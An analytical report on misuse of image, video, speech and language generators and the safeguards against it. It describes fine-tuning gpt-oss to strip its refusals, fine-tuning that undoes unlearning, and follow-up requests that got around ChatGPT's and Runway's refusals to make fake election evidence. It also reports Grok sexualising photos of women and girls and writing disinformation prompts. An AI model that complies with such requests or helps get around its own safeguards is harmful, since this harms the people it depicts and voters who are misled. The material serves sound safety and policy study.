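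The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model scored as well as before on general tests.

To improve its abilities in biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a practice system.

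The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and in biology also with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It generally did somewhat better than the other open models, but on most of the biology tests, at least one of those models already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

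In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and o3 remained ahead. Without hints, none of the models could complete the more realistic tests, which involved breaking into a small simulated network. The researchers attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, rather than to a lack of security knowledge.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

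The comparison was probably unfair to gpt-oss, because the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models for harm. With the same fine-tuning, those models might have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added less to the existing risk. But an attacker might find better training material than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues share Bengio and colleagues' concern that small increases in marginal risk can add up.

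OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Halving a dataset leaves a model plenty to learn from. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, instead used a filter meant to remove the dangerous subjects almost entirely.

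### The strongest open models of 2026

The gpt-oss results are a poor guide to the open models of late 2026, which are far more capable. Raschka estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro trails closed models by about three months. If open models have the same lag in hacking, then around the end of the year they will match the abilities that Forkast reported for GPT-6 Astra.

Comparable public tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral's Large 4 and their closest open rivals are hard to find. Testing how often these models refuse harmful requests would not be an adequate substitute, because OpenAI was able to remove nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals without making it less capable. Outside researchers can fine-tune the published weights and measure the results, but only after release.

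## Image and video generators

Hobbyists fine-tune image and video generators for harmful uses, much as OpenAI's specialists did with gpt-oss, but the hobbyists publish the results. The two main harms are sexual imagery of real people, including children, and convincing pictures of events that never happened. A sexual deepfake hurts the person it depicts even when everyone knows it is fake, whereas a fabricated scene of ballot fraud does little harm unless people believe it. Some safeguards therefore work against only one of these harms.

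### From base model to "undressing" app

Most people who make sexual deepfakes rely on work that others have done. *Video Deepfake Abuse* describes a supply chain in which a developer such as Alibaba or Stability AI first publishes the weights of a general-purpose model. Sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai host the files. Hobbyists download the model, specialise it for sexual content or for one person's appearance, and upload their version, often as an adapter, for others to use or alter again.

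Someone else then builds a website or app around one of these versions. A customer of an "undressing" app uploads a photograph of a clothed person, perhaps from a school yearbook, and receives a fake nude within minutes. They need no technical skill and never see the original model's licence or the filter that came with it.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies involved into 11 kinds. These include datasets, models and apps, as well as the search engines, advertising platforms and app stores that lead people to the apps, and the payment processors that let the apps earn money. Undressing apps are older than today's image generators. DeepNude, a 2019 app, had more than 95,000 active users. It could not produce pictures of men because its training data contained only women.

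A few developers and hosting sites supply many hobbyists and apps. Civitai reported that its users trained 446,000 adapters on the site in 2024, covering all kinds of subjects. A decision by one developer or hosting site can therefore affect far more people than the closure of one app.

### Which video models people use for sexual content

For *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Max Kamachee, Stephen Casper and their colleagues tried to measure which open video models people use most for sexual content. They listed every general-purpose video model on Hugging Face that dated from 2024 or later and had more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. On 8 October 2025, ten families of models met these criteria. They looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most had no way to count search results. They chose six Reddit communities (three of them sexual), Civitai, and a site that archives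 Civitai material.

The researchers searched for each family by name and calculated its share of the ordinary results and of the sexual results. A family with 10 percent of the ordinary results and 20 percent of the sexual ones has a ratio of 2, which suggests that people use it disproportionately for sexual content. The table gives both shares, with the ratio in brackets, for the four families the researchers single out.

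| Family | Results on Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 16% and 40% (2.5) | 41% and 62% (1.5) | 91% and 94% (1.04) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24% and 46% (1.9) | 9% and 8% (0.9) | no figures |
| HunyuanVideo | 9% and 6% (0.7) | 24% and 16% (0.7) | 3% and 5% (1.5) |
| LTX-Video | 11% and 0.5% (0.04) | 3% and 6% (2.3) | 6% and 1% (0.2) |

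Alibaba's Wan 2.x is the only family with a ratio above 1 in every column. Among videos on Civitai the ratio is barely above 1, because people there used Wan 2.x for nearly every video. The other three families exceed 1 in only one column each, which is weak evidence that people favour them for sexual content. Search results are a rough measure, since a post complaining about a model counts as much as one recommending it. The researchers could not count non-consensual imagery directly, so they had to assume that sexual content in general is a fair proxy for it.

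They also checked what the developers of the ten families had published about safeguards, and wrote to every developer. Only the developers of CogVideoX sent a reply, which was brief.

| Measure | Families whose developers mention it |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual material out of the training data | 2 (Wan 2.x in one sentence, CogVideoX by email) |
| Fine-tuning, unlearning or protection against tampering | none |
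| Testing whether the model can produce sexual content | 2 (Cosmos, and CogVideoX by email) |
| Staged release | none |
| Licence terms against non-consensual intimate imagery | 5 |

For LTX-Video, SeedVR2 and Mochi 1, the researchers found no mention of any of these measures. Nobody reported testing a model the way OpenAI tested gpt-oss, by first fine-tuning it for harm, although much of the misuse involves altered versions.

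A developer may have taken precautions without describing them, and the researchers read only reports in English. Developers' disclosures also do not correspond to how people used the models. Mochi 1 had a ratio of 0.05 on both Reddit and Civitai even though its developer mentioned no safeguards, while Wan 2.x had the highest ratio on Reddit even though Alibaba said it had filtered the data. People who make sexual videos probably choose a model mainly for its quality and the adapters available for it.

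### What the abuse figures count

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. According to the foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), 3,443 of these were videos, compared with 13 in 2024. The total rose by only 14 percent, so the number of still images must have fallen, from about 7,000 to fewer than 4,600. Offenders may have moved to video as the generators improved. The analysts placed 65 percent of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 percent of other criminal videos.

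The Internet Watch Foundation received 491 reports with realistic AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery in 2025, up from 193 in 2024 (*Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026). Each report can contain many images.

The newest figures come from children who used Report Remove, a British service for reporting sexual images in which they appear. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* counts 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake. There were 397 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate has more than doubled. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software. Part of the increase may also be due to more children having heard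 of the service.

| What the figure counts | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI images and videos that British analysts identified | about 7,040 in 2024 | 8,029 in 2025 |
| British reports containing such imagery | 193 in 2024 | 491 in 2025 |
| Children's reports of suspected fakes of themselves | 397 in 2025 | 420 in January–June 2026 |
| Those that met the legal threshold for abuse material | 221 in 2025 | 268 in January–June 2026 |
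| US reports involving generative AI | 4,700 in 2023 | 67,000 in 2024 |

The US figures, from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, are much higher partly because they include other kinds of exploitation. They can also rise sharply when one large company starts searching its own service more thoroughly for abuse.

The British counts of AI imagery may be too low, because an analyst who mistakes a generated image for a photograph will leave it out of the total. Analysts used to recognise generated images by their overly polished look, but the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that this no longer applied in 2025. None of the figures in the table cover adults.

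### Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok in large numbers to sexualise photographs of women and girls. Grok replied publicly, so the person in the photograph and everyone who knew her could see the replies. According to Ding and colleagues, users also gathered in Telegram groups to help one another make such images with Grok.

Estimates of the number of sexualised images conflict. *Video Deepfake Abuse* gives a peak of 7,751 an hour, which the researcher Genevieve Oh counted on 8 January 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of about 3 million in 11 days averages more than 11,000 an hour. An average cannot be higher than the peak, so Oh and the Center must have counted different things.

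xAI had less excuse than most companies would have had. It had deliberately allowed sexual content in its video generator, Grok Imagine, which is unusual among leading hosted models. The news site 404 Media had also reported in 2025, before the surge, that Grok would undress women in public on X.

X limited some of the sexual deepfakes after a backlash, but NBC News reported at the time that "Grok will still make the images". In January 2026, the British communications regulator Ofcom and the European Commission each opened a formal investigation into X.

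Existing law did not fit the case well. A US federal law requires platforms to take down reported intimate images, but victims can hardly keep up with thousands of new images an hour. Ding and colleagues add that several states have made it a crime to create such images but have not clearly defined who the creator is. A court might decide that the creator is the user who typed the request or xAI, whose model generated the image.

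The abuse in December would have been hard to predict from earlier measurements. In November 2025, *Video Deepfake Abuse* found Grok Imagine in 12.7 percent of results from sexual Reddit communities, a smaller share than in ordinary ones. But that survey covered video on Reddit, and the December abuse came from a tool for editing photographs on X. A company that adds a feature to a hosted model needs to assess the model again, even if people rarely misused its earlier features.

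### Checking the request, the photograph and the result

A hosted service can check the written request, any photograph the user uploads, and the finished image. Each check misses things another could catch.

A filter on requests can block explicit words with little computation before the model generates an image, but it is less reliable for requests that use ordinary words. Ding and colleagues cite a *WIRED* investigation that found people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photographs of clothed women to show them in bikinis. A swimwear shop might use nearly the same words to request a picture of a woman in a bikini.

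A service can compare an uploaded photograph with known abuse files, estimate whether the person in it is a child, or recognise a public figure. These checks can't establish consent, because the photograph doesn't show whether that person is the user or, for example, the user's classmate. The service could ask for a live selfie and compare the faces, but honest users would have to hand over more personal data, and fraudsters already use deepfakes to get past such checks.

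Checking the finished image does not depend on how the user worded the request, but a filter that looks for nudity will allow a picture of someone in a bikini.

The service can do better if it considers all three together. When the uploaded photograph shows a clothed person and the result shows the same face with much less clothing, the service can refuse without knowing who the person is or whether they agreed. This rule would also block some consensual uses. *Video Deepfake Abuse* notes that models need nearly the same abilities for consensual and non-consensual imagery, and that the law in some places probably protects consensual "nudification" as speech. Still, a general-purpose chatbot would lose little by refusing to undress anyone in a photograph, and producing non-consensual imagery is a much worse error than blocking a consensual use.

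Like other filters, these checks work only if the operator wants them to, and the operator of an undressing app has no reason to use them.

### Unlearning

In unlearning, the developer trains a finished image generator further until requests for sexual content produce something harmless or unrelated, and checks that the model still generates other images properly. Unlearning changes the model's weights, so it stays with the model after release.

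Most current methods are fragile. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, carefully worded requests or brief fine-tuning on a few examples can restore some of what the developer suppressed. The most durable method it describes is GIFT, which Abdalla and colleagues published in 2025. Models treated with GIFT resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content and could still learn from harmless images. The ability to keep learning matters because hobbyists and businesses choose open models largely to adapt them.

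It is hard to say how much protection 2,500 steps provides. A step can take very different amounts of computing in different models, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 10,000 steps that the text filter of O'Brien and colleagues withstood. The safeguard would probably stop someone who wanted an image quickly, but perhaps not a persistent hobbyist, who could then share an adapter. Unlearning nudity also does not stop a model from learning a real person's face.

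Nearly all of this research is on image generators. The same methods should work on video generators in principle, but none of the developers in the table of safeguards reported using any of these methods.

### Removal by hosting sites

Hosting sites can remove the adapters that people make from open models, but such bans have long pushed users elsewhere. In 2018, Reddit closed a community with more than 90,000 subscribers that put celebrities' faces into pornography. Many of its members moved to MrDeepFakes, which Ding and colleagues describe as both a place to share deepfakes and a forum for making them.

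In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models designed to recreate the appearance of real people. 404 Media called this a "major blow" to the makers of non-consensual pornography. Users responded by archiving more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Hugging Face left some of them up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

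Hugging Face already prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent. But an adapter that teaches a model someone's face need not contain a sexual picture, and its purpose may become obvious only when a user combines it with a model that can generate nudes. Civitai's ban on adapters that depict real people is easier to apply because moderators don't have to judge an adapter's purpose, but it also excludes harmless adapters, such as one for political satire.

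In May 2026, the researchers searched the two sites for words that people often use to signal sexual deepfakes and still found more than 29,000 models, most of them on Civitai. Some of the words are as general as "realistic", so an unknown share of these models are unrelated to abuse.

The re-uploads show that the files survived Civitai's ban, but not how many people kept using them. Someone who had browsed Civitai for a celebrity's face would have had to learn where the collection had moved. Hosting sites could make re-uploading harder by sharing digital fingerprints of banned files, though even a tiny change to the weights would produce a new fingerprint. Payment processors may have more influence than either site's rules, because a service that cannot charge customers has to find another way to cover its costs.

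### Does restraint matter once an unsafe model exists?

*Video Deepfake Abuse* rejects what it calls the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that a developer's safeguards on its new video model are pointless because anyone who wants sexual deepfakes can already use Wan 2.x.

The paper compares deepfakes with digital piracy. Pirated films have been available for decades, but a 2023 study found that removing links to them from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. This suggests that small obstacles can change what many people do. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who can't find a pirated film can pay for a legal copy, and there is no legal substitute for a fake nude of a classmate. But many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill, who will often give up if they can't find a working app.

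The paper also argues that early releases shape what comes later, because communities and tools develop around the first models that people can use freely. For example, people still use models trained on LAION-5B before the cleaned version appeared.

Filtering new video generators may limit misuse even though unsafe models already exist, because the technology is improving fast. Offenders who want more realistic results will need newer models, whose developers can still choose what to filter. But many Stable Diffusion users stayed with the 1.x versions when a filtered successor appeared.

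As with data filtering, the case against restraint is much weaker for casual users than for organised groups of child abusers. It also has little bearing on hosted services such as Grok, which was more convenient than any open model and whose users made millions of images with it.

### The Brennan Center's election tests

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested how easily people could use AI to fabricate evidence of election fraud before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers started with false claims that come up at every election, such as claims that workers stuff ballot boxes or that new ballots appear after the polls close.

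The researchers first asked major chatbots how to make fake evidence as convincing as possible, and all of them gave advice. They then asked for 100 prompts that would work in any image generator. Most refused because the prompts would spread disinformation, but Grok wrote them. The researchers used the prompts in a range of image, video and audio tools. Norden was surprised that the tools often added persuasive details nobody had requested, including government seals and real officials.

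EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that all six image generators in the study produced fake election material in the spring. Outputs from the wider study showed a person pushing a stack of ballots into a drop box, a government memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. When Ahmed and Doyle repeated the image tests in October, they found real improvement only at OpenAI (*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, 2026).

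| Generator | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Consistently drew cartoons instead |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | More realistic images, with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Made fakes | Little change |

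Some refusals were easy to undo. In the spring, a slower version of ChatGPT that reasons before answering declined to make a fake memo from the Department of Homeland Security. It offered one marked as fictional, and the fast version of ChatGPT then removed the mark on request. Ahmed also describes asking for a scene of ballot tampering from the video company Runway's tool, which drew the scene with ordinary mail instead of ballots. Gemini then put the ballots back. The request to Gemini was a small edit to an existing picture, and Runway could not know what happened to its image afterwards.

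The tests measured what the generators would make, not how much fake material voters saw or believed. The chatbots also mostly failed to recognise the fakes, even ones they had made.

### Cartoons instead of photographs

OpenAI's improvement came from changing the style of some ChatGPT images. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026, updated 20 October) explains that ChatGPT now produces cartoon-like illustrations when users request images of election interference or images that might discourage voting. The company wanted to reduce the risk that people would mistake an invented scene for evidence, while leaving room for social commentary.

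This is a sensible idea, because the service does not have to guess why someone wants the picture. A satirist can still make a point with a cartoon of a politician eating ballots, and a propagandist who requests the same scene gets a cartoon that nobody will mistake for security footage. The approach would not work for sexual imagery, because a cartoon nude of a real classmate can still humiliate her, and UK law prohibits child sexual abuse imagery even when it isn't realistic. The Internet Watch Foundation acted on 82 non-realistic AI-generated items of this kind in 2025, including cartoons and animations.

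Journalists soon found that ChatGPT did not always follow OpenAI's rule. In *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, Pearl (2026) describes asking for a security-camera image of someone throwing away ballots outside a polling place and receiving a cartoon. When Pearl asked ChatGPT to make the cartoon photorealistic, it did. ChatGPT had refused the same follow-up request from a reporter at the technology site CNET, who had tried a different scene.

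Gemini refused Pearl's original request outright, although Ahmed and Doyle had just found that it had become easier to misuse. Generators can respond differently to similar or even identical requests, so a single attempt is weak evidence of how well a safeguard works. A useful test repeats each request many times and tries the obvious follow-ups.

The rule also covers only part of election disinformation. A fake picture of a candidate in an embarrassing situation could fall outside a rule about election interference, because it may have nothing to do with ballots or polling places. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) found that OpenAI's new image generator illustrated false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* found that four popular image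 tools, including ChatGPT Plus, produced election disinformation in 41 percent of cases. The two tests used different requests, so the higher figure does not prove that safeguards have worsened.

### Models that both understand and draw

Older image generators have a fairly limited ability to interpret language. Many newer systems use a multimodal large language model, a single model that can converse, interpret images and generate them. Users can describe what they want in ordinary sentences and ask for changes.

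In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared five such models with two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version. They gave each model 1,184 prompts meant to elicit sexual, violent, hateful or otherwise unsafe images, and generated ten images per prompt. They switched off all external filters to test the models themselves, and used a classifier to label the results.

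The multimodal models generally produced more unsafe images than the Stable Diffusion models. On a set of long, detailed prompts, 28 percent of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were unsafe, as were 20 percent of those from the Turbo version. The rates for the multimodal models ranged from 30 percent for TokenFlow to 61 percent for Janus Pro.

The diffusion models were often safer only because they failed to draw anything recognisable. Leng and colleagues paired 50 prompts written in the slang of the message board 4chan with harmless versions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images, such as meaningless patches or scraps of text, for 80 percent of the unsafe prompts and 75.5 percent of the harmless ones. The worst multimodal models did so about 5 percent of the time. The classifier labelled nearly all of the damaged images from the unsafe prompts as safe.

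When the researchers translated the long prompts into Chinese, neither diffusion model produced any unsafe images, because neither understood the request. About 24 percent of the images from VILA-U, one of the multimodal models, were unsafe. A diffusion model with a better language component would probably lose this protection too. Developers who compare the safety of two generators should therefore also check how well each one follows harmless requests, since a generator may appear safe only because it doesn't understand the prompts.

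A filter that looks for forbidden words is less useful with these models, since the user can get the same image with an indirect description or in another language. The filter also has to consider earlier messages and images, because "Make it photorealistic" is a harmless request for most pictures but not for a cartoon of someone destroying ballots. But a model that understands an indirect request can also learn to refuse it. In October, the slower version of ChatGPT refused to make the fake Homeland Security memo, while the fast version drew it as a cartoon.

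## Speech and music generators

Developers of speech generators focus on whose voice the model copies, because the words of a fraudulent phone call can be ordinary. They can ask for proof that the speaker consented to the copying, release the model without the part that copies voices, or withhold the whole model.

### How a model copies a voice

Voxtral TTS, a text-to-speech model that Mistral released in March 2026, can copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Liu, Tacnet, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Voxtral TTS*, describe the process:

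1. The voice encoder divides the recording into 12.5 frames per second and describes each frame with 37 numbers. One represents mainly what the person is saying, and the other 36 represent how it sounds. Ten seconds of speech becomes 125 frames, or 4,625 numbers.
2. The model reads these numbers, followed by the text that the user wants to hear.
3. It predicts the new speech frame by frame, as numbers of the same kind.
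4. A decoder turns the numbers into sound.

Mistral's model can copy voices it never encountered in training. It learned to do this from examples in which Mistral gave it a sample of a voice and the transcript of another recording of the same voice, and it had to produce that second recording. It can also make a French speaker talk in English with a French accent, although Mistral did not train it to do so.

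How well a speech generator copies a voice depends on the length and quality of the sample. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner et al., 2026) describes a Turkish speech system that PatientDesk AI offers as a hosted service. Its copies improved as the sample grew from 5 seconds to between 20 and 30, but much longer samples made the model break down. Loud background noise in the sample made it skip 29 to 49 percent of the words. For a closer copy, the company spends about two minutes training an adapter on one to five minutes of speech. A podcaster is therefore easier to copy well than someone who appears only in a few noisy party videos.

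### Whether listeners can tell

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested whether a clone sounds like the right person and whether it sounds human. Participants judged a clone and the real voice to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

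People also make many mistakes with real voices. In *VIPBench* (2026), 1,290 listeners judged whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. They answered "same" for 69 percent of the pairs that were different recordings of one person, and for 26 percent of the pairs from two people. A clone therefore does not have to be perfect, because listeners already expect a person's voice to vary somewhat between recordings.

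The largest of these studies suggests that people have become more suspicious but no better at spotting fakes. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 participants, who heard real speech and the output of 138 systems. Participants correctly identified real speech 64.1 percent of the time, down from 72.7 percent in a 2021 study, while their accuracy on fakes stayed about the same. People who rated themselves as computer experts did only about four percentage points better than the rest. Müller and Choong conclude that the main danger is a loss of trust in genuine recordings. However, their participants knew to expect fakes, unlike someone who gets a call imitating a distressed relative.

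People's accuracy at detecting fake speech varies a great deal with the material. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier studies, many of which found accuracy between 60 and 80 percent. The method used to make the fakes could change the average by up to 20 percent. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people each judged 16 clips of scam calls and were right 37.5 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Individual scores ranged from 2 to 14 out of 16. With so few people and clips, the average may depend heavily on which clips the researchers chose.

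Most of these tests used strangers' voices, whereas many frauds imitate a relative or a boss. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that people who know a speaker very well, such as partners and close friends, may be harder to fool. By contrast, in one study in the cognitive-load review, participants who knew a professor recognised the clone of that professor's voice only 37 percent of the time. That result may not apply to partners and close friends, because people usually know their voices better than a professor's.

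Listeners are better at telling a cloned voice from a human one when they can compare the two. PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* describes an experiment in which participants heard a person and a clone speak the same sentence and picked out the human 70.4 percent of the time. The victim of a fraudulent call can't make that comparison because they hear only the clone.

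### What fraud figures measure

In the United States, people reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, but only some of those scams involved a cloned voice. The total also includes losses to criminals who posed as a bank or government agency by email, text message or in their own voice. The Commission's categories do not separate synthetic voices from human ones.

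Asking victims whether they had heard a clone would not give a reliable count of voice-cloning scams. The listening studies suggest that many victims of a clone would take it for a person, and that some who heard a human impostor would blame AI. Human impostors were persuading grandparents over the phone that a grandchild was in jail and needed money long before voice cloning existed. A reliable count would require a recording of the call or access to the criminal's computer, and investigators rarely have either.

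The shares that detection companies publish don't measure how much fraud involves audio deepfakes. Resemble AI's figure of 46 percent, for example, is the share of reported audio deepfakes that were meant for financial fraud. The share of fraud that involves audio deepfakes could be small today and still grow quickly, because voice cloning has become so cheap.

### Asking the speaker for consent

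The simplest consent check is a box that users tick to confirm that they have the right to use a voice. Inworld AI's *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describes such a check for the company's hosted service, along with an audio watermark and a decision to keep the weights private. A fraudster can also tick the box, so the check does not prevent the first unauthorized clone, but it gives the company grounds to close the account later.

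In 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* assessed products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Consumer Reports found that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. It called for a technical way to confirm the speaker's consent, and argued that products with minimal safeguards may already violate consumer protection law. Companies can change their sign-up process at any time, so the assessment is weak evidence of how the six services work at the end of 2026.

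A stronger check is to have the speaker give consent aloud. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposes generating a new consent statement, about 20 words long, that names the model. The speaker reads it into a microphone, and speech recognition software checks the words. Because the statement is new, existing recordings, such as a politician's old interviews, will not contain it. In Hugging Face's demonstration, the model then copies the voice from the consent recording, so the copied voice belongs to the person who gave consent.

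If a service has someone read a sentence aloud but copies the voice from other recordings, it also has to check that the same person is speaking in both. PatientDesk AI does this before it trains an adapter. It draws a sentence from about three million combinations, gives the speaker 15 minutes to read it, and then uses software to compare the reading with the uploaded recordings.

The comparison produces a score called speaker similarity. A neural network reduces each recording to a list of numbers that changes little when the same person says something else but differs from one person to another. If *a* and *b* are two such lists, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

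similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The score can range from −1 to 1, and the service accepts a reading if it reaches a chosen threshold. A higher threshold lets in fewer impostors but rejects more genuine speakers, for instance because they have a cold or a poor microphone.

Saygili and colleagues tested a threshold of 0.45 on 13 speakers. They report that it rejected 0.5 percent of genuine readings and accepted 0.45 percent of impostor pairs, or about 11 of 2,460. The 0.5 percent figure must be an estimate, because one rejection among the 84 genuine pairs would have been 1.2 percent. A larger test could give noticeably different rates.

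Wrongly accepting an impostor is also much worse than wrongly rejecting a customer, who can read another sentence, which is a reason to set the threshold high and limit the number of attempts. If each attempt had a 0.45 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, an impostor who tried to match 100 different people's voices would have about a 36 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

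A threshold that works in one system may fail in another. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) tested software for identifying whose voice a clone imitates, using professional voice actors. The results depended far more on the network used to represent the voices than on the model that made the clones. With one widely used network for English, 12 to 19 percent of the clones matched an innocent actor above the threshold. Voice actors are a hard case because they change their voices for a living, but ordinary speakers' voices vary too. In Saygili and colleagues' system, instructing a synthetic voice to speak in a different style lowered its similarity to its plain version from about 0.91 to between 0.64 and 0.80.

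The main weakness is that PatientDesk AI's test used other people as impostors, not clones. The company's own quick clones scored about 0.65 on average against real recordings of the same speakers, well above 0.45. Hugging Face acknowledges that someone could produce the required sentence with another speech model. PatientDesk AI's system refuses to speak any sentence it is currently using as a check, but the company can't control other models. A live reading therefore stops people who have only old recordings, and makes cloning more work for everyone else.

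PatientDesk AI requires the reading only for adapters. For quick clones, which need as little as three seconds of audio, it relies on the user's statement that the speaker agreed. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge this gap and plan to add live verification. They have no special policy on public figures, although a service could at least keep a list of well-known voices and refuse to clone them.

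Requiring a live reading excludes some people with a good reason to clone a voice. Someone who has lost the ability to speak may want to rebuild their voice from old family videos, but cannot read a sentence aloud to prove who they are. A service could verify such customers another way, perhaps through a speech therapist, but this would require staff as well as software.

### Releasing a model without its voice encoder

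Someone who runs a speech model on their own computer can bypass consent checks, so some developers of open models have removed the voice encoder from the download. The model can then speak only in voices that the developer has already encoded.

In July 2025, Kyutai released an open speech model with 1.8 billion weights but withheld direct access to voice cloning, in its words "to prevent abuse". It supplied hundreds of ready-made voices instead. It preferred this to a watermark, which users of an open model can easily turn off. People could donate their own voices to the collection, but Kyutai warned them in its *Privacy Policy* that it had limited means of enforcing its rules once the recordings were public, and advised anyone worried about harmful copies not to consent.

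Mistral also left the encoder out of the open version of Voxtral TTS. Without it, supplying a recording produces an error, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*. The model's download page, Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, lists 20 preset voices and directs users who want others to the company's hosted Studio. Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) explains that users can record a voice of their own in the hosted version.

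Mistral did not say why it left out the encoder, but the reason may have been commercial. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* notes that the open version's licence rules out commercial use, while Mistral charges for the hosted one. Either way, Mistral can monitor cloning on the hosted version and close accounts.

Outsiders have worked on replacing the encoders withheld from some speech models. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026), a study of SupertonicTTS, concluded that withholding the encoder "removed a convenience but not the capability".

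Removing the encoder probably still deters casual users, who see an error message and don't know how to fix it. But they can look for another model, and by 2026 there were several. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) accompanied an open model that can clone voices. Its developers urged anyone building a product with it to consider consent checks and watermarks, but required neither.

Six months after releasing the larger model, Kyutai changed course and released Pocket TTS with voice cloning. Kyutai prohibits cloning without "explicit and lawful consent" and disclaims liability for misuse. Its list of projects that use the model includes a screen reader and an audiobook tool, but also a modification for the video game *Hogwarts Legacy* that lets players talk to characters in their original voices. Kyutai does not mention whether the voice actors agreed.

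Pocket TTS also has a public version without cloning. Another developer used it for *Pocket TTS 100M ONNX INT8*, a package for voice assistants that speaks in a single preset voice. Many products need only one pleasant voice, so their developers would lose nothing if only the version without cloning were available. Withholding the encoder is a greater loss for products such as audiobook tools, whose users may want to hear their own voice or a relative's.

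### Withdrawing a model or holding it back

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, which can generate 90 minutes of conversation among up to four speakers. It removed the code eleven days later. Microsoft explained on the project page, *VibeVoice*, that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not describe what they had done or how many were involved.

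The withdrawal was incomplete, since in 2026 the same page still linked to the weights of the speech model, although Microsoft had disabled its online demonstration. Anyone who had saved the code during those eleven days could keep using it. Removing the code made the model harder for newcomers to run but could not affect the people whose behaviour had prompted the decision. In December 2025, Microsoft released a smaller speech model and added a set of ready-made voices for it.

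OpenAI had made the opposite choice in 2024. It announced Voice Engine, a model that could copy a voice from 15 seconds of speech, but gave access only to a small group of partners. They had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. OpenAI also recommended that banks stop using voices to verify customers' identities. A year later, it had still not released the model to the public.

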